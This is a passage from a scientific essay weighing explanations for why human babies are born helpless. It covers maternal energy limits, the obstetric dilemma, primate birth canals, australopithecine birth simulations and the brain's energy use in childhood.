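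Cordey and colleagues also worked out how large a baby would have to be for the curves to cross. At 2.1 times her basal rate, a woman can spend about 750 kcal a day more than she did before pregnancy. The average fetus weighs 2.97 kg in week 36. To need 750 kcal a day by week 40, it would have to reach 4.9 kg, using 354 kcal to maintain itself and 395 to grow. The babies in these studies averaged 3.35 kg, which by the same formula takes about 300 kcal a day. If anything, 4.9 kg is too low, because more than half of the 750 kcal goes to growing almost 2 kg in four weeks, and a baby that grew more steadily would have to be even heavier to need as much energy.

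This calculation refutes Dunsworth and colleagues' curves, but it understates the case for their underlying idea. A pregnant woman also has to support a bigger womb, a placenta, more blood and a heavier body. Monash University's *New research shows the true cost of reproduction across the animal kingdom* (2024) attributes about 96% of the energy used in human reproduction to such indirect demands. The fetus's own needs might therefore only have to be large enough to push the mother's total over the limit. In week 36, Goldberg's women were 134 kcal a day below 2.1, which is roughly the energy needed to maintain an extra 1.5 kg of baby. If the limit were 2.1, it could stop pregnancy from lasting much longer.

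Among all live births in the United States in 2022, 8.7% of single babies were born before 37 weeks, compared with 61.3% of twins and 99.0% of triplets (Furness 2025, *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*). The median weight was 3,300 g for a single baby, 2,420 g for a twin and 1,680 g for a triplet. Each twin is far too small for the pelvis to be the problem, so something else ends these pregnancies early. The cause could be the mother's limited energy supply, the stretching of the womb or a doctor's decision to deliver.

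But multiplying the median birth weight by the number of babies gives about 4.8 kg for twins and 5.0 kg for triplets. If there is a limit on the total, it is nearly 50% above the weight of a single baby. A mother carrying one baby therefore seems to give birth before she reaches whatever limit ends a twin pregnancy.

### How high is the ceiling?

The best evidence that human energy use has a long-term limit comes from sport. Thurber, Dugas and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events reveal an alimentary limit on sustained maximal human energy expenditure*, measured six runners in a race across the United States, who covered about a marathon a day, six days a week, for up to 20 weeks. They combined these figures with others from cycling, arctic trekking and pregnancy. For events longer than half a day, the highest metabolic scope on record falls steeply as the event gets longer:

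metabolic scope = 8.78 − 2.73 × log₁₀(days)

For 280 days, the usual length of pregnancy counted from the last period, the formula gives 2.1. This is weaker support for the EGG hypothesis than it seems, because pregnancy is one of the 11 points that Thurber and colleagues used to fit the line. The line also can't go on falling, because for a full year it gives 1.8, already below the Colombian women's 1.95 before they became pregnant.

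Thurber and colleagues conclude that the limit on energy use levels off at about 2.5 times the basal metabolic rate, and they think the digestive system causes this. They estimated how much energy people absorb by correcting their energy use for the weight they lost or gained. Endurance athletes absorbed about as much as inactive volunteers who overate, around 2.4 times their basal rate on average, however long the event lasted. Anyone who uses more than about 2.5 times the basal rate has to burn reserves and will eventually run out.

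Later work supports a limit near that level. *Ultra-endurance athletes and the metabolic ceiling* (Best, Sadhir and colleagues, 2025) estimated from the training records of 14 athletes that they averaged 2.43 times their basal rate over their hardest 30 weeks and 2.39 times over a year. Four exceeded 2.5, and the highest reached 2.74. *Maternal Energetic Strategies During Pregnancy* (Sadhir, 2025) followed endurance athletes through pregnancy and found that their energy use levelled off at about 2.5 times their estimated pre-pregnancy basal rate. They were much more active than other pregnant women, yet their metabolic scope was similar, so their bodies were probably saving energy elsewhere.

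The athletes also had smaller newborns. This is some of the most direct evidence that energy can limit a healthy pregnancy, although athletes differ from other women in more than exercise. It suggests that a mother near her energy limit may have a smaller baby rather than give birth earlier.

A ceiling of 2.5 times basal metabolic rate weakens the original argument. For the women in Goldberg's study, it would be 3,615 kcal a day, 712 more than they needed in week 36. That margin is more than twice the total energy needs of an average fetus at term. Cordey and colleagues calculate that the baby would have to weigh 6.9 kg for the curves to cross.

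A mother might be able to supply enough energy even for a baby that is as developed as a newborn chimpanzee. A seven-month-old weighs about 8 kg. Extending the same formula to that weight gives roughly 700 kcal a day, some 300 to 350 more than the fetus needs in week 36. The mother's total would then be about 2.2 times her basal rate, above the old ceiling but well below the new one. This rough estimate leaves out the energy needed for the larger placenta and for carrying the heavier baby, but the margin is large enough to cover a good deal of extra energy use.

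The EGG hypothesis may explain the timing of birth better among women who do hard physical work, as most women did for most of human history. If pregnancy had required as much extra energy from the Colombian women as from the women in Goldberg's study, their energy use would have risen from 1.95 to about 2.45, close to the higher ceiling. It reached only 2.09, because they used little more energy in late pregnancy than before it. They may have been avoiding a limit, but if so, hard-working women can avoid it without giving birth early, which makes energy a weaker explanation for when birth happens.

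### The higher cost of breastfeeding

Breastfeeding takes more energy than pregnancy. Among the Dutch women, metabolic scope reached 2.1 only about five months after birth, when they were feeding a much larger baby. Burkart and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the mother's energy supply started the evolution of human helplessness. If a woman can supply more energy to her baby after birth than before it, she was not at her limit when labour began. They add that energy would have become limiting only after brains had grown substantially.

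Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the extra energy demand comes later. Furness points out that nursing probably takes the least energy just after birth and takes more over the next six months. Birth therefore gives the mother some relief just when pregnancy requires the most energy. She also has more control over how much milk she gives than over what crosses the placenta.

A stronger reply is that mothers may be able to deliver the energy more easily through milk. They can make milk partly from their own fat, and by Ellison's account fat passes into milk more readily than through the placenta. If the limit is on digestion, as Thurber and colleagues think, stored fat helps because it has already been digested. The same limit would then allow a higher energy output after birth than during pregnancy, when the mother is still building up reserves.

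Cordey and colleagues dispute both parts of this reply. Experiments show that labelled fatty acids cross the placenta quickly, and most women seem to meet the energy needs of breastfeeding by eating more rather than drawing heavily on their fat. Even if the placenta could carry only a limited amount, that would be a different limit from how much the mother can produce. Defending the EGG hypothesis this way means returning to Ellison's original bottleneck and giving up much of what made the newer hypothesis more general.

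The energy account also leaves open why selection has not raised the limit. *Humans as inverted bats* classes it as an explanation of how birth happens when it does, which can be true alongside an evolutionary explanation of why. Dunsworth's essay treats the limit as simply a fact about bodies ("A limit's a limit!"). But Dunsworth and colleagues also suggest that human evolution raised the mother's energy use, and Thurber and colleagues think that selection for long-distance running could have raised the limit for pregnancy too. If the limit has moved before, its present level needs explaining, just as the width of the pelvis does. Biologists haven't settled the matter. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* (2026) still presents the mother's energy supply as a constraint on the timing of birth, along with the pelvis.

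### What starts labour

The evidence for Ellison's cortisol trigger comes largely from sheep, in which the fetus's cortisol rises sharply before birth. Cordey and colleagues argue that humans have no comparable surge. A human mother's blood also has more than ten times as much cortisol as her fetus's, and some of it crosses the placenta, so a rise in fetal cortisol need not mean that the fetus is starving. In a 2026 paper, Cordey and colleagues used real data on energy use and growth to compare hypothetical pairs of mothers and fetuses. They found no consistent relationship between these measures and the timing of birth, and no evidence that cortisol sets the timing in humans. They attribute newborns' helplessness to heterochrony, an evolutionary change in the timing or rate of one developmental process relative to others, and link this change to the difficulty of birth.

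The claim that a hungry fetus brings on labour by releasing cortisol may go too far. *Glucocorticoids in pregnancy* (2026), a review of the hormone family that includes cortisol, describes a late surge of these hormones in the fetuses of most mammals, including humans. But the hormones prepare the lungs and other organs for life outside the womb, so the surge may not be what causes birth. *Differences in cortisol levels between preterm and term infants* (2026), which pools earlier studies, reports lower cortisol at birth in preterm babies. Their levels should be higher if a burst of fetal cortisol commonly caused early labour, though immature adrenal glands could also explain the difference.

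No other single trigger for labour has replaced cortisol. In many animals, labour follows a fall in progesterone, the hormone that keeps the womb quiet during pregnancy. Human mothers show no clear fall in their blood, according to *Association Between First-Trimester Serum PAPP-A and Free β-hCG Levels and Gestational Duration* (2026), although the womb may stop responding to the hormone. Inflammation, hormones from the placenta and the ageing of the membranes around the fetus also seem to contribute. Several of these pathways can start labour, and they reinforce one another. An energy shortage could act through one of these pathways in some pregnancies, even if it does not normally determine when labour starts.

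### When mother and fetus disagree

Furness offers an evolutionary reason why the system is so complicated. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her saving some resources for later ones. A fetus is more closely related to itself than to its future siblings, so it does best by taking somewhat more than is best for the mother. Robert Trivers developed this theory of parent-offspring conflict in 1974, and David Haig applied it to pregnancy in the 1990s. Furness extends it to the timing of birth, arguing that the fetus should gain from staying in the womb slightly longer than is best for the mother.

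The American birth records give this some support. Deaths in the first weeks of life were rarest among single babies who weighed 3,500 to 3,700 g, but the average baby weighed 3,272 g. Deaths were also rarest at 39 to 40 weeks, while the average pregnancy lasted 38.45 weeks. The difference in weight is the better evidence, because preterm births pull the average length down and the median pregnancy, at 39 weeks, was already within the safest range. Illness can cause both an early birth and a death, so these figures don't show that a baby born early would have been safer if born later.

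The hypothesis also requires both the mother and the fetus to influence the date of birth, and the genetic evidence for this is good. In family studies, the fetus's genes account for 11% to 35% of the variation in pregnancy length and the mother's for 13% to 23%, with most of the rest due to the environment. The father also has an influence, which can only come through the genes he gives the fetus. Among women whose first baby was born very early, those who had their next baby with a different man were 33% less likely to have another very early birth.

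The evidence that these genes are in conflict is weaker. A study of 195,555 pregnancies found seven regions of the genome that affect the length of pregnancy through both mother and fetus, and in five of them the effects ran in opposite directions. In imprinting disorders, a child has too much activity from genes inherited from one parent. If fathers' genes favour a longer pregnancy, too much of their activity should delay birth, but preterm birth is more common in several of these disorders whichever parent's genes are overactive. Furness suggests that overactive paternal genes make the fetus so large that it has to be born early. That may be true, but a hypothesis that can explain both long and short pregnancies is hard to test.

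Conflict could operate alongside a pelvic or energy limit, because the fetus would gain by pushing closer to either one. It could also explain why human labour has so many overlapping triggers, although backup systems might evolve without any conflict. It can't explain a birth many months early, because Furness expects mother and fetus to disagree only over a narrow period late in pregnancy, when a human baby is still months short of a newborn chimpanzee's development.

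## Whether human babies are born early: other mammals and fossil hominins

The obstetric dilemma and the energy account both usually start from the claim that human babies are born early. Whether they are depends on how long human pregnancy would be expected to last, which biologists estimate in several ways that give very different answers.

### Early compared with what?

Judged by length of pregnancy and size at birth, human babies are born late, if anything, compared with other primates. Dunsworth and colleagues used other primates to predict the length of human pregnancy from our body mass, and the actual length is 37 days longer than predicted. Human newborns also have larger brains and bodies than expected for a primate of our size. According to Gómez-Robles and colleagues, a human baby weighs 6.0% as much as its mother, compared with 4.8% for bonobos, 4.3% for orangutans, 3.9% for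 chimpanzees and 2.3% for gorillas.

The answer changes when brain size goes into the prediction. Burkart and colleagues describe a model that uses a species' brain size and body mass, whether it lives in trees, whether it is active by day and whether it is an ape. For humans this model predicts a pregnancy of 11 months, two more than the real one. These are the main estimates, including Portmann's:

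| Basis for the expected date | Human birth is |
|---|---|
| Body mass | 37 days late |
| Stage of brain development at which great apes are born | about 6 weeks early |
| Brain size, body mass and way of life | about 2 months early |
| Newborn brain at 40% of its adult size | about 7 months early |
| Posture and movement like an adult's | about a year early |

Every estimate that puts human birth early depends on adult brain size. Even the last one does, because mammals with larger adult brains start walking later. So the disagreement is about whether a species with a larger adult brain should have a longer pregnancy. The timing of human birth needs explaining only if the answer is yes, in which case something has kept human pregnancy short.

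### Why the brain proportion at birth is so low

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 155 g at birth and 370 g in adulthood, which makes the brain proportion at birth 42%. With 375 g at birth and 1,350 g in adulthood, the human proportion is 28%. The human newborn's brain is therefore 2.4 times as heavy as the chimpanzee newborn's, while the human adult's is 3.6 times as heavy as the chimpanzee adult's:

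42% × 2.4 / 3.6 = 28%

If the adult brain had also grown by a factor of 2.4, it would weigh about 900 g. The newborn's brain would still weigh 42% as much as the adult's and would not seem small, even though it would be the same brain that human babies have now.

Gómez-Robles and colleagues compared brain size at birth, as a percentage of adult brain size, across 140 species of placental mammal, including 44 primates. The percentage varies widely, even within one order. Most primates and hoofed mammals are born with 25% to 75% of their adult brain size. Rodents and carnivores average about 25%, but some carnivores reach almost 75%. Humans, at slightly under 25% in this dataset, have the lowest percentage of any primate.

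To see how unusual the human proportion of adult brain size reached at birth is, the researchers reconstructed likely values for the ancestor at each fork in the mammal family tree. They then divided the change along each branch by the change expected from random drift over the same number of generations. A score near 1 means that drift could explain the change, and a much larger one suggests selection. The proportion fell more on the human branch than on any other, mostly because the adult brain grew larger. The newborn's brain also became slightly larger on that branch, with a score of 1.59, and pregnancy became slightly longer, with a score of 1.66, neither of which is far from what drift would produce.

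Bears also have a very low brain proportion for their order, but their cubs are tiny, so body and brain are both small compared with the adult's. In humans only the brain proportion is unusually low, and the newborn's body is large for an ape. No other outlier that Gómez-Robles and colleagues tested showed this combination.

They also calculated how much evolution a later birth would have required. A 16-month pregnancy, seven months longer than today's, would need a score of 8.02, and a 21-month pregnancy would need 9.88. No primate branch in their sample scores above 2.05 for pregnancy length. They conclude that humans could not have evolved such long pregnancies. That seems too strong, since the human brain proportion changed at a record rate, and a record rate for pregnancy length can't be ruled out either. The comparison does show that a pregnancy of 16 or 21 months is a strange thing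 to expect of an ape.

Among primates, newborn and adult brain sizes rise roughly in proportion. Gómez-Robles and colleagues find that humans depart from this pattern because the adult brain is larger than expected, not because the newborn's is smaller. But the newborn's brain is still smaller relative to the adult's than the primate pattern predicts. Comparing humans with the reconstructed ancestor shows which of the two changed more, and this rules out a newborn brain that shrank or a pregnancy that got shorter. It does not explain why the newborn's brain did not enlarge in proportion to the adult's, as it generally does in other primates. A tight pelvis or a limited energy supply could have restricted that enlargement without ever making the newborn's brain smaller.

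Newborn whales, elephants, rhinoceroses, horses and seals mostly have brains about 40% to 50% of adult size, so a big adult brain doesn't by itself produce a low brain proportion at birth. This suggests that something else keeps the proportion low in humans. However, most of these mothers weigh several times as much as a woman, and some weigh many tonnes, so a large newborn brain takes up a much smaller share of their space and energy.

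### Where birth falls in the brain's development

Size is a crude measure of maturity. Neuroscientists have also compared species by the order of events in the development of their nervous systems, such as the formation of particular groups of nerve cells or the start of myelination in a particular tract. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) describes a model based on 271 such events in 18 mammals. The events happen in much the same order in all 18, though at very different speeds, so each event can have one score that applies to every species, from 0 for the earliest event to 1 for the latest.

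A formula then turns the score into a date. For a species with a pregnancy of G days and an adult brain of B grams, an event with score s happens on this day after conception:

ln(day) = 1.241 + 0.368 ln(G) + s × (1.474 + 0.257 ln(B))

The formation of nerve cells in the primate cortex needs an extra term, but it ends long before birth. Birth happens on day G, so setting the day to G and solving for s gives the score at birth. This is 0.69 for humans, with a pregnancy of 275 days and a brain of 1,350 g, and 0.73 for chimpanzees, with 227 days and 370 g. Gómez-Robles and colleagues report 0.695 for humans and between 0.728 and 0.756 for the great apes.

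Human babies are therefore somewhat less developed at birth than newborn apes. They would need a pregnancy of 321 days, about six and a half weeks longer than the actual one, to reach the apes' stage if the pace of development stayed the same. In the formula, however, species with longer pregnancies develop more slowly. Allowing for this raises the figure to about 350 days, or 11 weeks longer than the actual pregnancy, which is still far short of the extra year Portmann proposed.

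According to the formula, a species with a human-length pregnancy and a chimpanzee-sized brain would be born at a score of about 0.77, further along in development than any great ape. The longer human pregnancy makes babies more developed at birth, but the larger brain more than offsets this by lengthening the whole developmental schedule.

Cusack and colleagues place human birth relatively late on the scale. By then most parts of the brain have formed their nerve cells and sent out their main fibres, whereas mice are born before many of those fibres have grown. They take this as a sign that the pelvis is not the main reason for human helplessness. But mice are a poor standard, because the obstetric dilemma concerns a difference between humans and their close relatives. On the same scale, humans are born a little earlier than apes.

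Few events in brain development fall in the interval. Gómez-Robles and colleagues applied the formula to fossil hominins, the species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees, and looked at the 215 events in the brain itself. Only 13 fell before birth in some hominins and after it in others. Twelve of these are the start of myelination in some part of the brain, and the other is the start of a sensitive period in vision. Between living humans and living apes, only five or six of the 13 fall on different sides of birth. One is the start of myelination in the main body of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. By the formula, this begins a few days before birth in a chimpanzee and about four weeks after birth in a human.

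These dates are less certain than they look. The model's predictions correlate with observed dates at 0.993, but the events span such a long period of development that even this correlation could be compatible with errors of several weeks around birth, which is at least as large as the difference between humans and apes. For the fossil species, the length of pregnancy is also a guess. The first estimates ran from 168 days for *Ardipithecus*, an early hominin, to 313 for Neanderthals. Gómez-Robles and colleagues considered these so unrealistic that they compressed them all into a range of 245 to 275 days.

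A more basic limitation is that the formula calculates the score at birth from only two numbers, the length of pregnancy and the size of the adult brain, and not from examining newborns' brains. If the pelvis had made human babies less mature without changing either number, the score would be the same.

Direct observations mostly suggest that newborns are not grossly immature. Cusack and colleagues review brain scans in which the newborn's long-range connections already look much like an adult's. Newborns have recognisable networks for hearing, vision and movement, and even for the control of attention and planning. Touching different limbs activates different places in the brain, even in babies born preterm. Nobody has comparable scans of newborn apes, so these results can't show whether human newborns are less mature than apes. Behaviour offers a better comparison. Chimpanzees are ahead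 in large movements, but Gómez-Robles and colleagues report that social behaviour and fine control of the hands seem to develop at a similar pace in both species.

Across all the mammals in the sample, species born with a larger share of their adult brain size tend to be born at a later stage of development. Among primates alone, the link is weak and just misses statistical significance. So a baby born with 28% of its adult brain size need not be much less mature than one born with 40%, and this percentage is a poor measure of human helplessness, though it is the most popular one.

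### A limit on growth instead of on the date of birth

If human pregnancy is not short, the pelvis can't have made birth earlier. Supporters of the obstetric dilemma can instead argue that obstetric limits changed the way the brain grows, which is the heterochrony that Cordey and colleagues propose.

Selection might enlarge a chimpanzee-sized brain through genetic changes that make it larger at every age. If these changes raised the adult brain to 1,350 g and kept the chimpanzee's ratio of newborn to adult brain size, a newborn's brain would weigh about 565 g, rather than the 375 g it weighs in humans. Other changes would add growth mainly after birth. If babies with 565 g brains got stuck in the pelvis, selection would favour this later growth, and the date of birth need not change.

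The pattern of brain growth fits this fairly well. The brain grows fastest after birth in altricial mammals and before birth in precocial ones. Gómez-Robles and colleagues cite a comparison in which humans belong with the precocial species, but are born closer to the moment of fastest brain growth than the other species in that group. The human brain therefore keeps growing very quickly during the first year, when a chimpanzee's has already slowed.

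The same pattern would appear even without an obstetric limit if larger brains take longer to build. Gómez-Robles and colleagues prefer this explanation. They found that on primate branches where adult brain size increased quickly, newborn brain size as a proportion of adult size tended to fall quickly too. The correlation is −0.48, or −0.24 without extreme cases such as humans. Since most of these primates do not walk upright, the correlation seems to reflect a general rule of primate growth. But part of it is arithmetic, because dividing by a larger adult brain size gives a smaller proportion.

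Cordey and colleagues' version also makes fewer predictions than the one it replaces. The old version predicted a short human pregnancy, which could be checked. In the new one, the newborn's brain is smaller than it would have been with a roomier pelvis, and testing that directly would require comparison with a species that never existed. An energy limit would have the same effect on growth, so evidence of changed growth can't show whether the pelvis or energy is responsible. A species that had the human pelvis without the human brain, or a tight birth without either, could help answer that question.

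### Tight births without upright walking

In 1949 the Swiss anthropologist Adolph Schultz overstated how much room great ape babies have at birth, according to an article by Lia Betti and Nicole Torres-Tamayo republished by allAfrica (2026). He compared the newborn's head with the birth canal in humans and seven other primates, and drew the great apes' canals as long ovals with plenty of space around the head. His work led anthropologists to believe for decades that only humans had a tight birth. Schultz measured from the top of the sacrum to the top of the pubic bone, as doctors do with women. In other primates the sacrum sits higher and only its lower part borders the canal, so his measurement included space the baby never passes through.

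Torres-Tamayo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3D scans of 130 adult females from 29 primate species, measuring the actual entrance to each birth canal. According to Nature Asia's *Evolution* (2026), the press release for their study, the entrances of non-human primates were on average 11% smaller than the old method's estimates, and in some species more than 18% smaller. Humans still had the tightest fit of any ape. But in bushbabies, tamarins and squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head was larger than the entrance to the mother's pelvis. Betti and Torres-Tamayo put the heads of squirrel monkeys and tamarins at about double the size of the canal. These small tree-living primates don't walk upright or have especially large brains.

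Squirrel monkeys and bushbabies can give birth to large-headed infants because the mother's pelvis can widen. X-rays taken in the 1990s show that a squirrel monkey's pelvic bones separate temporarily during labour. A female bushbaby's pubic bones never meet, and the tissue between them can stretch. Many monkey infants also enter the birth canal face first, which takes less room. Birth is still dangerous, and many squirrel monkey mothers and infants die.

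Chimpanzees are closer to us, and their births may be less easy than people thought. Female and male chimpanzees differ in the shape of the pelvis much as women and men do, which would be odd if chimpanzee births were as easy as they look in Schultz's drawings. This puzzle led Webb, Fornai and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual exacerbation of obstetric constraints during hominoid evolution*, to simulate chimpanzee births in three dimensions. They found the middle of the birth canal about as constricted as in humans. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues found that other apes have room to spare, but they measured the entrance to the canal, which is higher up. Webb and colleagues conclude that the fit became tighter gradually over the evolution of apes, rather than suddenly in our upright ancestors.

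Difficult births are common among mammals, and the risks of human birth are not exceptional. In *Humans are not unique* (2026), Grunstra reviewed the records for placental mammals and found birth difficulties across a wide range of species.

These findings refute the idea that a tight fit at birth needs an explanation unique to humans. A common argument for the obstetric dilemma infers from the tight fit alone that upright walking and big brains must have come into conflict. The findings weaken this argument too, because bushbabies have an even tighter fit and no such conflict.

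Different species can arrive at a tight fit for different reasons, so the monkeys don't rule out a role for walking in humans. Squirrel monkeys have a tight fit because their babies are very large for the mother's body. In humans, the canal also lost depth when the pelvis changed shape for upright posture. Humans may not be able to open the pelvis during birth as the monkeys do. Betti and Torres-Tamayo point out that an upright body needs a firm pelvic ring, and that women whose ring opens too far during birth can suffer severe pain and have trouble walking.

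In non-human primates with very tight births, newborns still have a larger share of their adult brain size than human newborns do, so a tight fit does not in itself lead to a less developed baby. It could do so only where the pelvis can't loosen. The obstetric dilemma therefore depends less on how tight human births are than on how rigid the human pelvis has to be.

### Simulated births in australopithecines

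The australopithecines, early hominins that lived in Africa between about 4 and 2 million years ago, are close to a test case because they walked upright but had brains hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. If their newborns' brains were small relative to adult size, an enlarged adult brain could not be the reason. An energy shortage would also be an unlikely reason, since a chimpanzee mother can meet the energy needs of a fetus with a similar-sized brain.

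Nobody has measured the brain of a newborn *Australopithecus*, so researchers estimate its size using the pelvises of adult females. In *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern*, Frémondière, Thollon and colleagues (2022) simulated birth using three female skeletons, the best known of which is the 3.2-million-year-old "Lucy" from Ethiopia. The bones are incomplete and partly crushed, and anatomists have rebuilt them in different ways, so the simulations included seven reconstructions. They scaled the skull of a human fetus to hold a brain of 180, 145 or 110 g. For an adult brain of about 400 to 430 g, the usual primate ratio of newborn to adult brain size predicts roughly 180 g at birth, and the human ratio predicts 110 g. In the simulations, each head sank through each pelvis under gravity, and the sacrum could tip backwards by up to 2 cm.

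A birth canal is not bare bone, however. From scans of women in labour, Frémondière and colleagues estimated that the compressed tissue between the two sets of bones is 9.5 to 12.6 mm thick. The lower figure comes from births that ended in a caesarean. Australopithecine females weighed 40% to 60% as much as women do, and thickness should scale with the cube root of body mass. That gives

∛0.4 × 9.5 mm = 7.0 mm and ∛0.6 × 12.6 mm = 10.6 mm

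as the range for australopithecines. They counted a birth as possible if the head left a gap of at least 7 mm at the tightest point.

Two years later, Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues (2024), in *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation*, used a different method. They took 36 measurements from each of 131 mothers and babies at a hospital in Marseille and found the combination that best separated caesareans from other births. They then applied this combination to six australopithecine reconstructions, each with the same three sizes of baby. The table shows the number of reconstructions in which an unassisted birth was possible or, for the 2024 study, the most likely outcome.

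| Newborn brain | Bone only (2022) | With soft tissue (2022) | Comparison with modern births (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 g | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| 145 g | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| 110 g | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

Frémondière and colleagues conclude from both studies that the average australopithecine newborn's brain weighed about 110 g, or 25% to 28% of its adult size. These babies would then have been secondarily altricial like ours, long before the great expansion of the brain, and upright walking would be the cause. This would strongly support Washburn's version of the dilemma, in which the birth canal lost depth.

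The case against the 180 g head is good, because that head does not fit even without soft tissue. But the argument depends on the 145 g head in the middle row. A newborn brain of 145 g would be 34% to 37% of adult size, close to the lower estimates for chimpanzees, which would leave little to explain. In the South African skeleton known as Sts 14, the 145 g head left gaps of 5.9 and 6.2 mm, about a millimetre too small for the assumed thickness of soft tissue. The reconstructions of Lucy alone differ by more than that. It is also not obvious that a thickness measured in women applies to another species. Frémondière and colleagues themselves report that chimpanzees give birth with considerably less room between the baby's head and the sacrum than humans have.

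The 2024 study is weaker evidence than it first appears. The formula recognised 19 of the 24 caesareans in Marseille and wrongly predicted a caesarean for only 9 of the other 107 births. But it was derived from these same births, and a formula based on 36 measurements and 131 births can easily fit chance features of the sample. The women were also not typical, since each had a medical reason for a pelvic scan. A more serious problem is that the formula predicts a caesarean for half of the reconstructions even with the smallest head. For Lucy, the estimated chance of a caesarean is 44% with one reconstruction and 84% or 85% with the other two. Frémondière and colleagues write that the choice of reconstruction has little effect, which is hard to reconcile with those estimates.

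The formula probably doesn't work well outside the range of pelves it was built on, though the result could also mean that australopithecine babies were even smaller than 110 g. Lucy's inlet is only 58% as deep as it is wide, compared with an average of 78% in modern women, and no woman in the group used for that modern figure has an inlet so flat. A flat inlet counts heavily towards a caesarean in the formula, so nearly every australopithecine will look like a difficult case.

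Burkart and colleagues date the change much later. They take the sign of altricial development to be a brain that keeps growing at the fetal pace after birth. They argue that this appeared millions of years after hominins began to walk upright, and that walking therefore did not start the process that led to helpless babies. They think shared care of infants came first. They also write that early obstetric limits were not linked to walking, citing a 2024 paper by Frémondière and colleagues, but that paper attributes the limits to the changes that walking brought.

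Their late date rests on a single 2004 study of early brain growth, based on the skull of one *Homo erectus* child. *Homo erectus* had a larger brain than the australopithecines and lived after most of them. Gómez-Robles and colleagues cite other work that finds the human pattern already present in *Homo erectus*, and list the 2004 study as the exception. On the other side, Frémondière and colleagues point to an australopithecine child who died at about 2.4 years old and whose brain seems to have been growing almost as slowly as a human's. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a brain can be small for its age if it was small at birth or if it grew slowly afterwards, and we can't tell which from a child who died at that age.

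The fossils therefore leave the date when hominin babies became less developed at birth uncertain by a million years or more. The obstetric dilemma could be right whether the date was early or late. Its usual form requires both a large brain and an upright pelvis, so it predicts that the change came only when brains expanded, long after hominins began to walk. A late date would count against Frémondière and colleagues' claim that upright walking alone was enough. An early date would be more damaging to the energy account, which gives no reason to expect helpless babies in a species with an ape-sized brain.

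## Why growth stays slow for years after birth

A limit on pregnancy can explain only a small part of human childhood. If Portmann was right that babies are born a year early, moving that year back into pregnancy would still leave about seventeen years of growing up. On lower estimates of how early birth comes, almost all eighteen years would remain.

A limit on brain size at birth could help explain slow body growth in infancy, but not much beyond it. If the pelvis or the mother's energy supply keeps the newborn's brain small, more of the brain's growth has to happen after birth, which leaves less of the child's food for the rest of the body. But if humans had the same ratio of newborn to adult brain size as chimpanzees, a human newborn's brain would be only about 190 g heavier. Portmann's figures imply a brain of about 900 g at the first birthday, so a baby makes up the difference in four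 or five months. The body is still growing fast at that age, and it grows slowest at about five, when the brain is nearly full size.

The limit that birth places on head size could also have slowed growth for years afterward, if selection kept newborns' heads small by slowing the development of the whole brain and that slow pace continued after birth. Whether this happened depends on what makes human neurons develop slowly, which biologists have begun to find out by growing them in the laboratory.

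### The brain's share of a child's energy

Children gain weight 30 to 100 times more slowly than non-primate mammals of our size, a pace more typical of reptiles, according to *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity Risk?* (Kuzawa and Blair, 2019). Anthropologists have long suspected that the brain takes energy that would otherwise go into growth, but they had no good figures for a child's brain. Older estimates assumed that a gram of brain uses the same energy at every age. They usually put the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at 87% at birth and 44% at age five, figures that *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* repeats.

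Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, replaced the assumption with measurements. They took existing PET scans, which show how fast brain tissue takes up glucose, its main fuel, and combined them with MRI scans, which show the size of the brain:

brain's share = (glucose used per gram of brain × grams of brain) / (body's resting energy use, converted to grams of glucose)

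A gram of newborn cortex takes up about 30% less glucose than a gram of adult cortex, but by early childhood it takes up twice as much as the adult's. The brain's share of the energy budget therefore rises after birth, even though the brain is largest relative to the body at birth:

| | Boys at birth | Boys at peak | Girls at birth | Girls at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resting energy | 52.5% | 66.3% | 59.8% | 65.0% |
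| Share of total daily energy | 35.4% | 43.3% | 38.7% | 43.8% |

The brain's use of glucose peaks at four to five years, when children also gain weight most slowly. As that use declines, body growth speeds up in proportion until puberty. In adults the brain takes only 20% to 25% of resting energy. Since a five-year-old's brain has almost stopped growing, most of the extra energy probably goes to its synapses, the connections between neurons, which are near their peak density at that age.

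PET scans involve radiation, so doctors give them to children only for medical reasons. The whole curve is based on 29 children and seven adults, whose scans showed no obvious abnormality. Its shape is probably still right, because later studies of blood flow to the brain found a similar peak in early childhood.

The causal claim is less secure. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014), the press release for the study, presents slow growth as having evolved to free fuel for the brain. Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*, a Harvard profile, extends Kuzawa's findings to the whole of childhood, with learning that required more energy slowing growth and delaying maturity. But the cause could also run the other way. If growth had slowed for some other reason, a small body would have left more energy for a brain that uses a lot of it.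 Some of the correlation also comes from the measure itself, because a sl—growing body uses less energy at rest, which raises the brain's share. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since the brain's absolute use of glucose peaks at the same age.

Comparing children of the same age is a better test of whether brain and body compete for energy. If they do, the children whose brains use the most should be the thinnest. Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022), in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, measured blood flow to the brain in 42 children up to the age of 12. On average, it peaked at 5.6 years, close to the age when children were lightest for their height, 4.9 years. But after adjusting for age, they found no connection between a child's blood flow and weight for height. The sample was small and they measured each child only once, so they could easily have missed a modest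 trade-off. Still, the evidence for the trade-off consists of averages that change together as children get older.

Growth itself also takes little energy. At its peak, a boy's brain uses 167 g of glucose a day, or about 630 kcal, out of a total of some 1,450. A five-year-old gains roughly 2 kg a year. Even at a generous 6 kcal per gram of new tissue, that takes about 33 kcal a day, so doubling his growth rate would require only the energy in one more small biscuit. Staying small saves more, because a small body takes less energy to maintain. At rest, everything except the brain uses only about 320 kcal a day, and a body twice as heavy might use nearly twice that. The brain's energy demands are therefore a better reason for staying small for years than for growing slowly in any given year.

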